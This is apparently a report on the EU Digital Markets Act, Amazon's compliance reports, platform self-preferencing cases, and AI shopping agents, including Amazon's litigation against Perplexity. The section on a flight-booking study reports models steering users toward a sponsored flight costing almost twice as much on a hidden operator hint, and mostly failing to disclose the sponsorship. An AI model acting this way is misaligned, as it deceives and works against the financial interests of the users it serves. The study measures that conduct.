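The Act lists types of "core platform service", including marketplaces, search engines and virtual assistants. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), written for the first review of the Act, sets out the thresholds above which it presumes that a company is a gatekeeper:

- The company had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one.
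- The service had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU in each of the last three years.
- It also had at least 10,000 business users in each of those years.

A company can try to rebut the presumption. By April 2026, the Commission had received 15 such requests. It accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five further. The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPad operating system. In April 2026, the Act covered 23 services run by seven companies. Amazon has been a gatekeeper for its marketplace and its advertising services since September 2023, and had to comply from March 2024.

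### The duties on data and ranking

Article 6(2) forbids a gatekeeper from using its business users' non-public data in competition with them. The ban covers data that those users' customers generate and data from supporting services such as payment and delivery. It also covers aggregated data, so a marketplace owner may not use the total sales of folding kettles to decide whether to stock one, unless sellers can see that total too.

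Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own products or services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. The Act's definition of ranking includes cases where the user sees only one result, so a single recommendation counts. Unlike in Google Shopping, the Commission does not have to show that rivals depend on the gatekeeper for visitors they cannot replace. The Act also has no general efficiency defence.

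Article 8 requires the gatekeeper to ensure and demonstrate compliance, even if no one has accused it of a violation. To impose a fine, the Commission must still explain why the company's measures fall short, and the company can contest this in court.

### How the Commission can check

Each gatekeeper must send the Commission a compliance report every year and provide a public summary. It must also have a compliance unit that is independent of its operations and led by a senior manager. The Act requires an independent audit of a separate report on how gatekeepers profile consumers, but not of the compliance report.

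If the Commission doubts what a company reports, it can demand information, including access to data and algorithms. It can inspect the company's premises, have staff explain how its systems work, and appoint outside experts and auditors. It can also order a gatekeeper to keep relevant documents, which might prevent evidence from being lost, as Google's deleted chats were. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% if the company repeats a similar breach within eight years. The Commission can add daily penalties until the company complies.

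Most enforcement happens through informal talks, which the Commission calls regulatory dialogue. The Commission reports that gatekeepers have refrained from problematic behaviour because of its scrutiny, but it gives no examples. The effect of Article 6(2) is therefore especially hard to judge from outside, since users may never see the changes it causes.

One unnamed gatekeeper told the Commission that its lawyers check a random sample of data-access requests every week. If one request in 100 is improper and the lawyers check 50 a week, their sample will include an improper request in about 40% of weeks, and almost certainly at least once in ten weeks. But the checks would miss a pricing system with permanent access to the same data, because permanent access requires no further requests.

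### What Amazon's 2026 report lets a reader check

Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report* (2026), dated 5 March, covers Article 6(2). Amazon reports that it reviewed the automated systems behind its retail arm's decisions on product range, stock and prices, and that none of them takes in non-public seller data. It audits new systems and proposed changes to existing ones. Employees who make these decisions must pass a training course every year, and Amazon restricts and monitors their access to the data.

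Much depends on what counts as competing with sellers. Amazon counts the retail decisions just described but not decisions about operating features of the store as a whole. Suppose a shopping assistant uses sellers' private sales and return figures to decide which kettle to recommend. Amazon could call this operating a store feature, even if the assistant often recommends a kettle that Amazon sells. Some exception is reasonable, because a marketplace can hardly rank products well without sales data, but this one could cover most of what a marketplace owner's agent does.

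Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report, Annex 1* (2026), which covers Article 6(5), repeats the company's earlier statement that its search models do not distinguish its own products from those of other companies. But the models use past purchases, so they could still preserve an earlier advantage.

The annex also explains how Amazon's brands get labelled placements in search results without bidding in the advertising auction. Amazon calculates a value for the placement and shows its own product if that value exceeds the value of the winning advert. For example, if the placement's value is 90 cents and the winning advert's is 80 cents, Amazon's product appears. Shoppers can see the label, but the annex does not give the formula for the placement's value, which determines how often Amazon's products appear instead of adverts.

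| | Article 6(2), seller data | Article 6(5), ranking |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can verify | Amazon's public promise not to use the data; the existence of a complaints channel | Positions, labels, prices and which offers appear |
| Depends on Amazon's own reviews | Retail systems take in no non-public seller data; access controls work | Search models ignore who owns or sells a product |
| The monitoring trustee from the 2022 commitments checks | The retail arm's use of seller data | The choice of the Featured Offer and the second offer |
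| Missing from the public version | Names of systems, audit results, number of breaches found | Model weights, the placement formula, test results |

The public report does not include the trustee's findings. Amazon mentions no similar outside check on its search results or on the placements for its own brands.

In its template for these reports, the Commission asks for indicators of whether the measures work. For Article 6(2), Amazon refers to the 2022 consultation on its draft commitments. That consultation collected opinions before Amazon had carried out the commitments, so it can't show whether the measures work. The Commission also asks for a summary of complaints, and Amazon answers by describing how sellers can complain. Amazon withholds the name of its head of compliance, who is a company lawyer and has worked there for a decade. It also withholds the number of times he has reported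 to the board, although the template tells companies to give ranges for confidential figures instead of removing them.

Many of the answers on Article 6(5) are "Not applicable", because Amazon says it never favoured its own products and so had nothing to change. The annex therefore does not explain the drop in the search advantage of Amazon's brands that Waldfogel measured in late 2023. These gaps matter more to outsiders than to the Commission, which receives the full report and can demand the underlying data.

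### The Google Search decision and the inquiry into Amazon

The Commission opened proceedings against Alphabet, Google's parent company, on 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after the duties took effect. Google had removed some links to its own services from its results page and given rival comparison services more opportunities to appear. A year later, Alphabet reported that it had made no further changes and maintained that it complied.

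In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), decided on 23 July, the European Commission found that Google Search breaches Article 6(5) by ranking Google's own services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games more favourably than similar services from other companies. The Commission ordered Google to end the breach and explain how it will comply. *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a total fine of €890 million, which also covers restrictions in Google's app store. Google can challenge the decision in court.

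The proceedings took almost 28 months, although the Act sets a target of 12. The Google Shopping investigation took more than six years and concerned only one service. The Act therefore seems to have made enforcement faster and broader, though it is still slow for a market that changes as quickly as AI.

The Commission has made no comparable decision on Amazon. In March 2024 it began gathering information on whether Amazon favours its own brands. This was a step short of formal proceedings, and the inquiry was still open in April 2026. Trade associations told the Commission during the review that the Buy Box algorithm treats sellers unfairly, but their complaints do not establish a breach.

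In June 2026, the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's cloud business should also be a gatekeeper, according to Retail Gazette's *EU targets Amazon and Microsoft cloud dominance in 'Big Tech' crackdown* (2026). Designation would extend Article 6(2) to that business. Some respondents to the review had asked for this because cloud providers can collect a great deal of data about customers they also compete with.

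### Which AI agents the Act covers

The Act has no category for AI agents, but its duties apply when a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service. The European Commission confirmed this in its review and said it was monitoring AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google's search results. By the same reasoning, Article 6(5) applies to Rufus, which is part of Amazon's marketplace.

Amazon seems to accept this, but its annex has only one sentence on Rufus, which says that the explanation of product search is also relevant when Rufus recommends products from the store. The annex does not explain how Rufus narrows the search results to a few products or decides what to say about them. Ranking fifty kettles neutrally does little for sellers if Rufus then recommends only two of them and describes one more favourably.

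The Act does not cover most outside agents. The Autorité de la concurrence puts the combined market share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in AI agents at more than 84%, and only Google was a gatekeeper at the time of the Commission's review. The Commission could designate an AI service as a virtual assistant or a search engine, since the Act already lists both. But a service must meet the user thresholds for three years, so an assistant that first passes them in 2026 cannot qualify on that basis until the end of 2028. Some respondents wanted a shorter period for AI services, but the Commission kept the three years, partly because it can designate a service that falls below the thresholds. It is also unclear who would count as a chatbot's business users.

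It is less certain how Article 6(2) applies to AI. The Commission says the article may apply if a gatekeeper uses business users' private data to compete with them in providing AI services. But if an assistant uses sellers' data to help Amazon sell kettles, Amazon is competing with them in selling kettles rather than in providing AI services. The general wording of Article 6(2) could cover this, but the review does not discuss it.

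Respondents to the review disagreed about whether the Act needs to change. Many wanted stricter enforcement of the existing duties, while many others wanted new rules, such as a separate category for generative AI. A smaller group, including gatekeepers, thought it was too early to intervene. The Commission did not propose a new category, but it plans to monitor whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants and whether it needs a market investigation into adding AI services to the list.

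France's authority was similarly cautious in July 2026. It recommended applying existing law fully, trying non-binding guidance before new legislation, and making any new rules at EU level. It also called for vigilance about the criteria agents use to select, rank and recommend services, and for public experts to do more technical analysis of agents. It suggested that the Commission consider adding marketplaces that distribute AI models to the Act's list, but this addition would not cover shopping agents.

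### The dispute over rules set in advance

The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research organisation, argues that rules of this kind restrict integrated products before anyone has shown that the products cause harm. For example, showing a Google map beside restaurant search results favours Google's own service but also saves the user a step. Under Article 102, Google could try to prove that this benefit outweighs the damage to rival maps.

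Some businesses say Google's changes have already hurt them. According to the European Commission, one trade association reported that some retailers had lost 40% to 50% of their unpaid search traffic, and small hospitality businesses reported falls of 20% to 30% in web traffic or direct sales. These figures come from groups that want the rules changed, and they do not isolate the effect of Google's changes. But some loss is plausible, because giving comparison services more space leaves less for hotels' own sites. Amazon complains that compliance costs have stalled investment and damaged the customer experience without making services more affordable. Farronato and colleagues estimate that shoppers would gain nothing if Amazon moved its own brands down the results, which also supports the objection.

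The Commission replies that Google can comply while preserving a good user experience, and that it is up to Google to propose how. Waiting for proof also has a drawback, since a late judgment could not bring back the visitors that comparison services lost when Google demoted them. But the Commission can also move quickly without the Act. Its interim order on WhatsApp took about six months under ordinary competition law, although it had to meet stricter conditions.

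The objection is weaker against Article 6(2), because keeping rivals' private data from a retail department removes no feature that shoppers use, although the department might stock its products less well as a result. It is also weaker for an agent such as Rufus than for a map in search results. Reserving the top of the page for Google's own map necessarily favours that map, but Amazon can keep Rufus in its store and still have it treat every seller's products alike.

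## How AI shopping agents choose and who may send them

Even if a marketplace ranks its products neutrally, an AI agent may choose among them in a biased way. In experiments since 2025, researchers have found that agents react to a product's place on the page, to labels such as "Overall Pick" and to hints from the company that deploys them. None of the experiments below tested an assistant run by a marketplace, so they show how an agent could favour its owner, but not whether any does. A marketplace may also block outside agents. Amazon has gone to court to keep Perplexity's agent out of its store.

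### Eight products in a mock shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop whose pages they could change. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, taken from real Amazon listings in categories such as staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. An agent received a screenshot and a request to buy something suitable for a typical person, and put one product in the basket. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

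The researchers generated 500 pages for each of the eight categories, shuffling the products and randomly changing their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. Unlike the studies of Amazon's rankings, this experiment assigned labels at random, so if agents chose labelled products more often, the labels were the cause.

The researchers then estimated how much each trait adds to a product's score, U. The chance that the agent chooses product *j* is:

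P(j) = exp(U(j)) / [exp(U(1)) + … + exp(U(8))]

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the product's odds by about 2.9. If the agent would otherwise choose the product 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. The label raises them to 2.9 to 9, or about 24%. The other effects work in the same way:

| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
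|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position mattered too, but differently for each model. If all eight products were identical, an agent without any bias would choose each position 12.5% of the time. The published estimates imply these shares instead:

| Position on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
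|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Bottom row, last | 5% | 4% | 12% |

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The position bias also remained when they received a plain ranked list of data instead of a screenshot, so it does not come from how they read images. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top. Test results for one version may therefore not apply to the next.

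The agents also made simple mistakes. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time. When one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 28.7% of the time. Allouah and colleagues did not run the same tests on people, who also favour the top of a page, so the study doesn't show whether shoppers would do better on their own. The agents also couldn't open product pages, and a real user would usually say more about what they wanted.

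### What a marketplace can do to an outside agent

The "Overall Pick" result matters most for self-preferencing, because the marketplace awards that label. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label offset a price increase of 92%, so a €26 kettle could cost about €50 with the label and be chosen just as often. The researchers had assigned the label at random, so it carried no information, but the agents still treated it as a recommendation. If a marketplace gave the label mostly to its own products, an outside agent with no stake in them would pass the favouritism on to its users. Anyone who saw only the agent's choices might blame the company behind the agent instead of the marketplace.

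Advertising still works on agents, although they penalise the "Sponsored" label, because advertisers normally pay for a better position. For GPT-4.1, moving from the bottom row to the top outweighs the penalty. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen in the bottom row would have an estimated chance of about 20% as a labelled advert in the top row.

The agents never bought the Amazon Basics stapler. Its price or rating may explain this, and one product is not enough to establish a pattern. But the result illustrates a risk for a company that sells its own products on a marketplace it runs. Although it can design its search page to favor those products, it can't control which products another company's model prefers.

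Sellers can adapt to those preferences. The researchers gave an AI model a product's features and its competitors' market shares and asked it to rewrite the product's description without inventing anything. They ran the same 200 shopping trials with the old description and the new one. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, while one raised the share of an iPhone cover by 23.6 points.

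Only one seller rewrote its description in each trial, so the gains might shrink if every seller did. A marketplace owner would then have an advantage, because it can learn which wording works by comparing how agents respond to every seller's listings, while an independent seller has to experiment with its own.

### A sponsored flight at almost twice the price

The agents in the mock shop worked only for the shopper. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington, tested a flight-booking assistant that also worked for an operator, which earned a commission from certain airlines. The operator's instructions suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. The assistant had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much as the other.

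Of the 23 models tested, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen 3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They chose the sponsored airlines at random each time so that a model's bias toward a particular airline could not explain the result.

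The models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed richer, averaging 64% of the time for users whose messages suggested a well-paid occupation and 49% for users who seemed poorer. A test that used only one kind of customer would miss this difference. Some models recommended the sponsored flight even to users who could afford only the cheaper one. This happened in 21% of those trials on average.

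In a second experiment, the user asked the assistant to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, but when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, the best performer in the first experiment, was among the worst in this one because it left out the sponsorship in 98% of cases, although it never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the user's choice. Another AI model classified these replies, so the exact percentages depend partly on its judgement.

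The study measured whether models would follow an operator's hint about what it wanted, and a shop assistant given the same hint might also push the expensive ticket. The study can't show that any company gives its agent such instructions, and the sponsors were airlines owned by other companies, not by the operator. It does show that one mild sentence, which no user would see, was enough to make most models act against the user's financial interests.

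Even if an auditor read an agent's instructions and found nothing wrong with them, they would still have to test the agent, because instructions don't settle how a model behaves. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

### Later tests

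Users may be able to protect themselves with a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models and added four prompts that an ordinary user could write. The strongest cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero on two OpenAI models. But the test had only two flights, and a comparison table can't protect a user if the agent leaves the best offer out of it.

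The same study found that a written description of such a test is often not enough to reproduce its numbers, partly because a model can answer differently each time. According to the study, the question has become practical because OpenAI began piloting adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue from them within six weeks.

*TourMart* (2026) comes closer to testing an owner's agent. It is a tool for measuring whether a travel platform's AI agent steers travellers towards options that pay the platform a commission. Its agents ran on two families of models, Qwen and Llama, and the paper leaves tests with human readers for later work. *Ads for Agents* (2026) begins to measure adverts that reach agents through the software tools they use. A user might see an agent's recommendation without ever seeing the advert that came before it.

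An agent's choice of sources also matters to shops. For its *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), the French Autorité de la concurrence tested how two AI agents refer to sources when they recommend products. An agent may consult many websites and cite only a few. A shop whose site the agent reads but does not cite helps to produce the answer but gets no visit in return.

The authority presented the experiment as an illustration of how such recommendations work, so it is weak evidence of how often any particular shop loses out. A gap between the sites an agent consults and those it cites is also not in itself a sign of favouritism, because a good answer has to leave most sources out. Detecting favouritism would require knowing whether the agent drops comparable sites at different rates depending on who owns them or whether they have a partnership with its provider. French shopping sites still get less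 than 5% of their traffic from agents, though the Autorité de la concurrence reports that the share could approach 25% by 2030.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

All these tests assume the agent can reach the shop. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) objected to shopping by the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon then sued in federal court in California, alleging that the assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

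Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from 1986, and on a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She saw "strong evidence" that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop. In her view, the customers' permission was not enough because Perplexity needed Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The appeals court suspended the injunction soon afterwards, so Comet could keep shopping during the appeal.

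### Who "accesses" a website

On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. The federal law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the three judges had to decide who that was when Comet opened a page on Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the steps on which they relied:

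1. The user asks Comet's assistant to find or buy something.
2. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant sends screenshots of the page from that computer to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions on what to click, and the browser carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's in this sequence. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because the court considered it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (opinion quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

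The answer was not obvious. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung had suggested that the user instead gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. Amazon also had a precedent in Facebook's win against Power Ventures, which gathered people's social media accounts in one place and carried on after Facebook objected. The judges thought the facts were different because Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers itself. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law would expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using an agent, and courts are supposed to interpret unclear criminal laws narrowly.

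The ruling depends heavily on where the software runs. Some agents open websites in a browser on their provider's servers. The provider's computers would then contact Amazon directly, and a court could reach the opposite result even if the shopper typed the same request. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's analysis, expects courts to look closely at what each provider does and sees no clear point at which the provider becomes responsible.

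The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", as quoted in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September.

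### Security, advertising and choice

In its letter, Amazon makes a serious case about security. Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making risks harder to manage by deliberately hiding the agent's identity. If a shop can't tell an agent from a customer, it can't easily stop an agent that criminals have taken over.

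Amazon added that Comet made shopping worse, for example because it did not let customers add a product to a delivery they had already scheduled. This argument is weaker, because customers who value that option can open Amazon's own app or choose another agent, and a missing feature does not justify Amazon making that choice for them.

Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stifle a competitor, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with adverts, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout. Amazon objected that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper, who does much more than fill in a form. The court did not choose between the comparisons, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)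 reports that it said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Both companies' criticisms of each other are probably right. Amazon earns a great deal from adverts in its search results, and an agent that looks at a page and buys one product replaces a customer who would have browsed those adverts. But this commercial motive doesn't rule out a real security risk. If Amazon refused to admit an outside agent that identified itself, met a published security standard and ignored adverts, security would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

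A marketplace that can recognise an outside agent can protect customers from it, but it can also refuse the agent, slow it down or show it different offers, and the user would have no way of noticing. An agent that hides its identity avoids this treatment and leaves the marketplace unable to defend against it.

### Blocks after the ruling

Amazon soon used the route that the court had left open. Meta, which had earlier shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp, launched an AI assistant called Muse in September 2026, and some people sent it to shop on Amazon. From the evening of 20 September, Amazon blocked Muse and showed these users a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated its Conditions of Use. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

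Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because a secure store supplies them without showing them to the agent. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Amazon also compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is weaker for a marketplace that may be dominant, because a dominant company that refuses to deal with a rival can face questions under competition law that a restaurant would not.

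On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, this time relying on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The judges had limited their ruling to the facts before them, so new evidence about how Comet works could change the result. No court has yet made a final decision on whether Amazon may block Comet.

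Amazon has other ways to limit the information available to outside agents. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had prohibited two OpenAI crawlers from visiting its site, one that fetches live pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question and one that serves OpenAI's search engine. OpenAI's agents were then handling around 50 million shopping queries a day. The August ruling does not obviously help OpenAI, because these crawlers visit websites on its behalf and do not run in a customer's browser. An agent without access to Amazon's pages will recommend fewer of Amazon's offers, and a tester might mistake this for bias against Amazon.

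### What Amazon's own assistant can learn

Amazon's own assistant faces none of these barriers. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Customers had to click an icon to use Rufus, but the new assistant answers some queries in the ordinary search bar by default. Many people will therefore use the platform owner's agent without choosing to.

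Amazon's objections to outside agents indicate what it thinks its own service does better. It complained that agents like Muse bypass the personalisation in its store and show people products that ignore their shopping history, and that Comet could not add to an existing delivery. An outside agent in a customer's account can read some of that history, because the account displays it. It cannot read the records behind the store:

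| Information | Amazon | Provider of an outside agent | Independent seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, reviews and labels on product pages | Yes | Yes, unless blocked | Yes |
| A shopper's past orders on Amazon | Yes | If the shopper gives it access to the account | Only orders for its own goods |
| Sales, visits and refunds for every seller | Yes | No | Only its own |
| What shoppers tell the assistant | In its own assistant | In its own agent | No |

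The table lists the data each company can hold, which does not prove that the company uses it. Amazon's promise to keep non-public seller data out of its retail systems does not clearly cover its shopping assistant.

Conversations are the newest item in the table, and they can contain information that sales records lack. Suppose 300 people in one month ask the assistant for a folding kettle that works on both European and American voltage. If no seller offers one, this demand won't appear in sales records. A search log may contain the words "dual voltage", but an assistant can also ask what the kettle is for and how much the shopper would pay. If 200 of the 300 mention a budget of about €40, Amazon's retail arm could order the product with a fair idea of demand and price before any seller knew the demand existed.

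This differs from copying a successful kettle, because no seller has paid for failed launches to discover what people want. The objection that Amazon profits from other people's risks is weaker here, although sellers still can't compete for an opportunity they can't see. Other conversations reveal information much more like private seller data. A shopper might tell the assistant that she rejected a kettle because reviewers say the lid leaks and she plans to carry it in a rucksack. The seller learns only that somebody visited the page and left, while Amazon could learn why and fix the lid on its own version.

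EU rules may treat the two cases differently. Amazon's commitments and Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act protect data that arise from sellers' business on the marketplace, including data from their customers. This protection seems to cover a remark about one seller's kettle, but it may not cover a wish a shopper expresses before looking at any product, because it is hard to say which seller's data that would be.

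Companies that run outside agents also collect conversations, which can cover many shops. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that a stored history makes an agent more personal and also harder to leave for another. Amazon loses this information whenever a shopper moves to an outside agent, so it would have a reason to keep such agents out even if they were perfectly secure.

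## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main legal cases, starting with those about data and ending with those about display. The last column gives the level of legal certainty: an allegation (1), a preliminary finding (2), a commitment decision (3), an infringement decision or liability judgment (4), or a judgment upheld on final appeal (5).

| Case | Data or control | How it became an advantage | What brought it to light | Evidence that decided it | Years to latest ruling | Level |
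|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, seller data (EU) | Sellers' private sales records | Less risk in choosing, pricing and stocking products | Commission's questions from 2016; sellers' complaints | Amazon's answers about its systems, untested in court | 6 | 3 |
| Meta, Onavo (Australia) | Traffic of rival apps | Early warning of competitors | Press report, 2017 | Wording of app-store listings | 7 | 4, consumer law |
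| Kakao Mobility, trip data | Rivals' driver and trip records | A view of rivals' business | Rivals received the demand | The demand itself | 3 | 4, on appeal |
| Google, search defaults (US) | Users' searches and clicks | Contracts kept similar data from rivals | Government suit, 2020 | Contracts; proof that users rarely switch | 15 or more | 4, on appeal |
| Meta, Marketplace (EU) | Advertisers' data; space on Facebook | Free targeting and free visitors | Terms and pages that rivals could see | Contract terms and the tie | 7 | 4, on appeal |
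| Google, ad exchange (US and EU) | Rivals' bids; auction rules | A last chance to outbid rivals | Publishers noticed some of the rules | Internal documents and testimony (US) | 11 | 4, not final |
| Amazon, ad auctions (US) | Advertisers' bids; the price rule | Higher charges to winners | Agencies' suspicions, 2021 | No ruling yet | – | 1 |
| Google Shopping (EU) | Order and design of search results | Own service on top, rivals demoted | Foundem's fall in the rankings | Experiments and traffic records | 17 | 5 |
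| Google Search (Digital Markets Act) | Order and design of search results | Better places for its own services | Visible results pages | Unequal treatment on those pages | 2 | 4, not final |
| Amazon, Buy Box (EU) | Choice of the Featured Offer | Assumed perfect ratings, among others | Commission's questions | Amazon's records, untested in court | 6 to 7 | 3 |
| Naver, shopping search | Ranking of products | Rules that applied only to rivals or only to itself | KFTC inquiry after Google Shopping | Dated changes and emails, but too little on harm | 14 | 4, under review |
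| Coupang | Ranking and employee reviews | More visible and better-rated products | KFTC inquiry | Counts of promoted products and reviews | 5 | 4, on appeal |
| Kakao Mobility, dispatch | Choice of taxi | More calls for its own franchise | Reports to the KFTC | Court saw no clear discrimination | 6 | Annulled, on appeal |
| Meta, WhatsApp (EU) | Access for AI assistants | A ban, then a fee | Published terms | The terms and the fee | Under 1 | 2, but binding |

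The years are approximate and run from the start of the conduct, though some start dates are legal conventions. The European Commission dated Amazon's use of seller data from 1 January 2017 because it considered Amazon dominant from that day, so Amazon may have used the data before then. For the Digital Markets Act, the count starts when the Act's duties took effect.

### Rulings on data and rulings on display

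Only Google Shopping has reached level 5, and it concerns display rather than data. No competition case about data has got past level 4. Rivals could see both Meta's terms on advertising data and Kakao Mobility's demand for trip records for themselves. Both led to infringement decisions, which the companies are contesting. At a hearing in July 2026, Kakao Mobility and the KFTC still disagreed about the role of the company's general taxi-hailing service (Lee, 2026, *Kakao Mobility rejects claims it disadvantaged rival South Korean taxi operators*).

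The American ruling on Google's ad exchange comes closest to a judgment against hidden use of rivals' data. But Google also ran the auction in which it used their bids, so it combined the data with control over the outcome. The theory in the Amazon seller data case relied on data use alone, but it is still only a preliminary view.

Cases tended to move faster when rivals could see the conduct in writing. The KFTC took about three years to decide on Kakao Mobility's data demand, and the European Commission took less than one to issue its order on WhatsApp. Google Shopping took nine and a half years to reach an infringement decision, and the case on Google's ad exchange took about eleven. But there are few cases, and other things also delayed the slower ones. In Google Shopping, the Commission spent 18 months, from March 2013 to September 2014, on a settlement that failed.

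### Seeing the conduct

To win, an authority usually has to see what the platform does and show that its conduct isn't ordinary ranking by quality and that it harms competition. The FTC's case against Meta failed before reaching these questions because the judge found no monopoly power.

The main obstacle in the cases about Amazon's seller data, Onavo and Google's ad exchange was that the conduct was hard to see from outside the company. The same difficulty delayed the suits over Amazon's ad auctions and Project Nessie. Outsiders suspected the conduct in several of these cases, but the details came from leaks or from documents and answers that the companies had to provide.

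Secret display rules are easier to suspect than secret use of sellers' data because the businesses that lose out can compare their results. Taxi drivers can count their calls, for example, but sellers have nothing similar to count when a marketplace's purchasing system reads their sales records. Kwon, in *Fair Trade Commission Investigates KakaoT for Alleged Unfair Practices*, quotes the KFTC's vice chairman as saying the agency had received reports of a major taxi platform concentrating its calls on affiliated taxis.

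The same problem affects remedies. In 2025 the KFTC allowed the shopping sites Gmarket and AliExpress to form a joint venture on condition that they keep their South Korean customers' data technically separate for three years. Wolters Kluwer reports that Hwang Lee, a professor at Korea University, questioned whether anyone could monitor how the venture processes data internally.

### Telling favouritism from ordinary ranking

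Because of this problem, the KFTC has so far lost the Kakao Mobility dispatch case, in which the company said it was rewarding drivers who accepted more calls. The KFTC has appealed to the Supreme Court, according to MLex's *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing ruling*. The agency also lost its claim about extra points for Naver's videos for the same reason, at least for now, because Naver had reviewed the videos it promoted.

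*Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing* (Lee, 2026) reports that a June 2026 hearing in Coupang's appeal centered on whether a shop's ranking should reflect its business judgment or a product's objective quality. Both sides relied on the Supreme Court's Naver ruling. According to Kim & Chang, Naver's law firm, the Supreme Court held that a company may design its ranking around its own values and business strategy and need not disclose them, as long as the ranking doesn't deceive shoppers. If that is the law, showing that a better product ranked lower does little to prove a violation.

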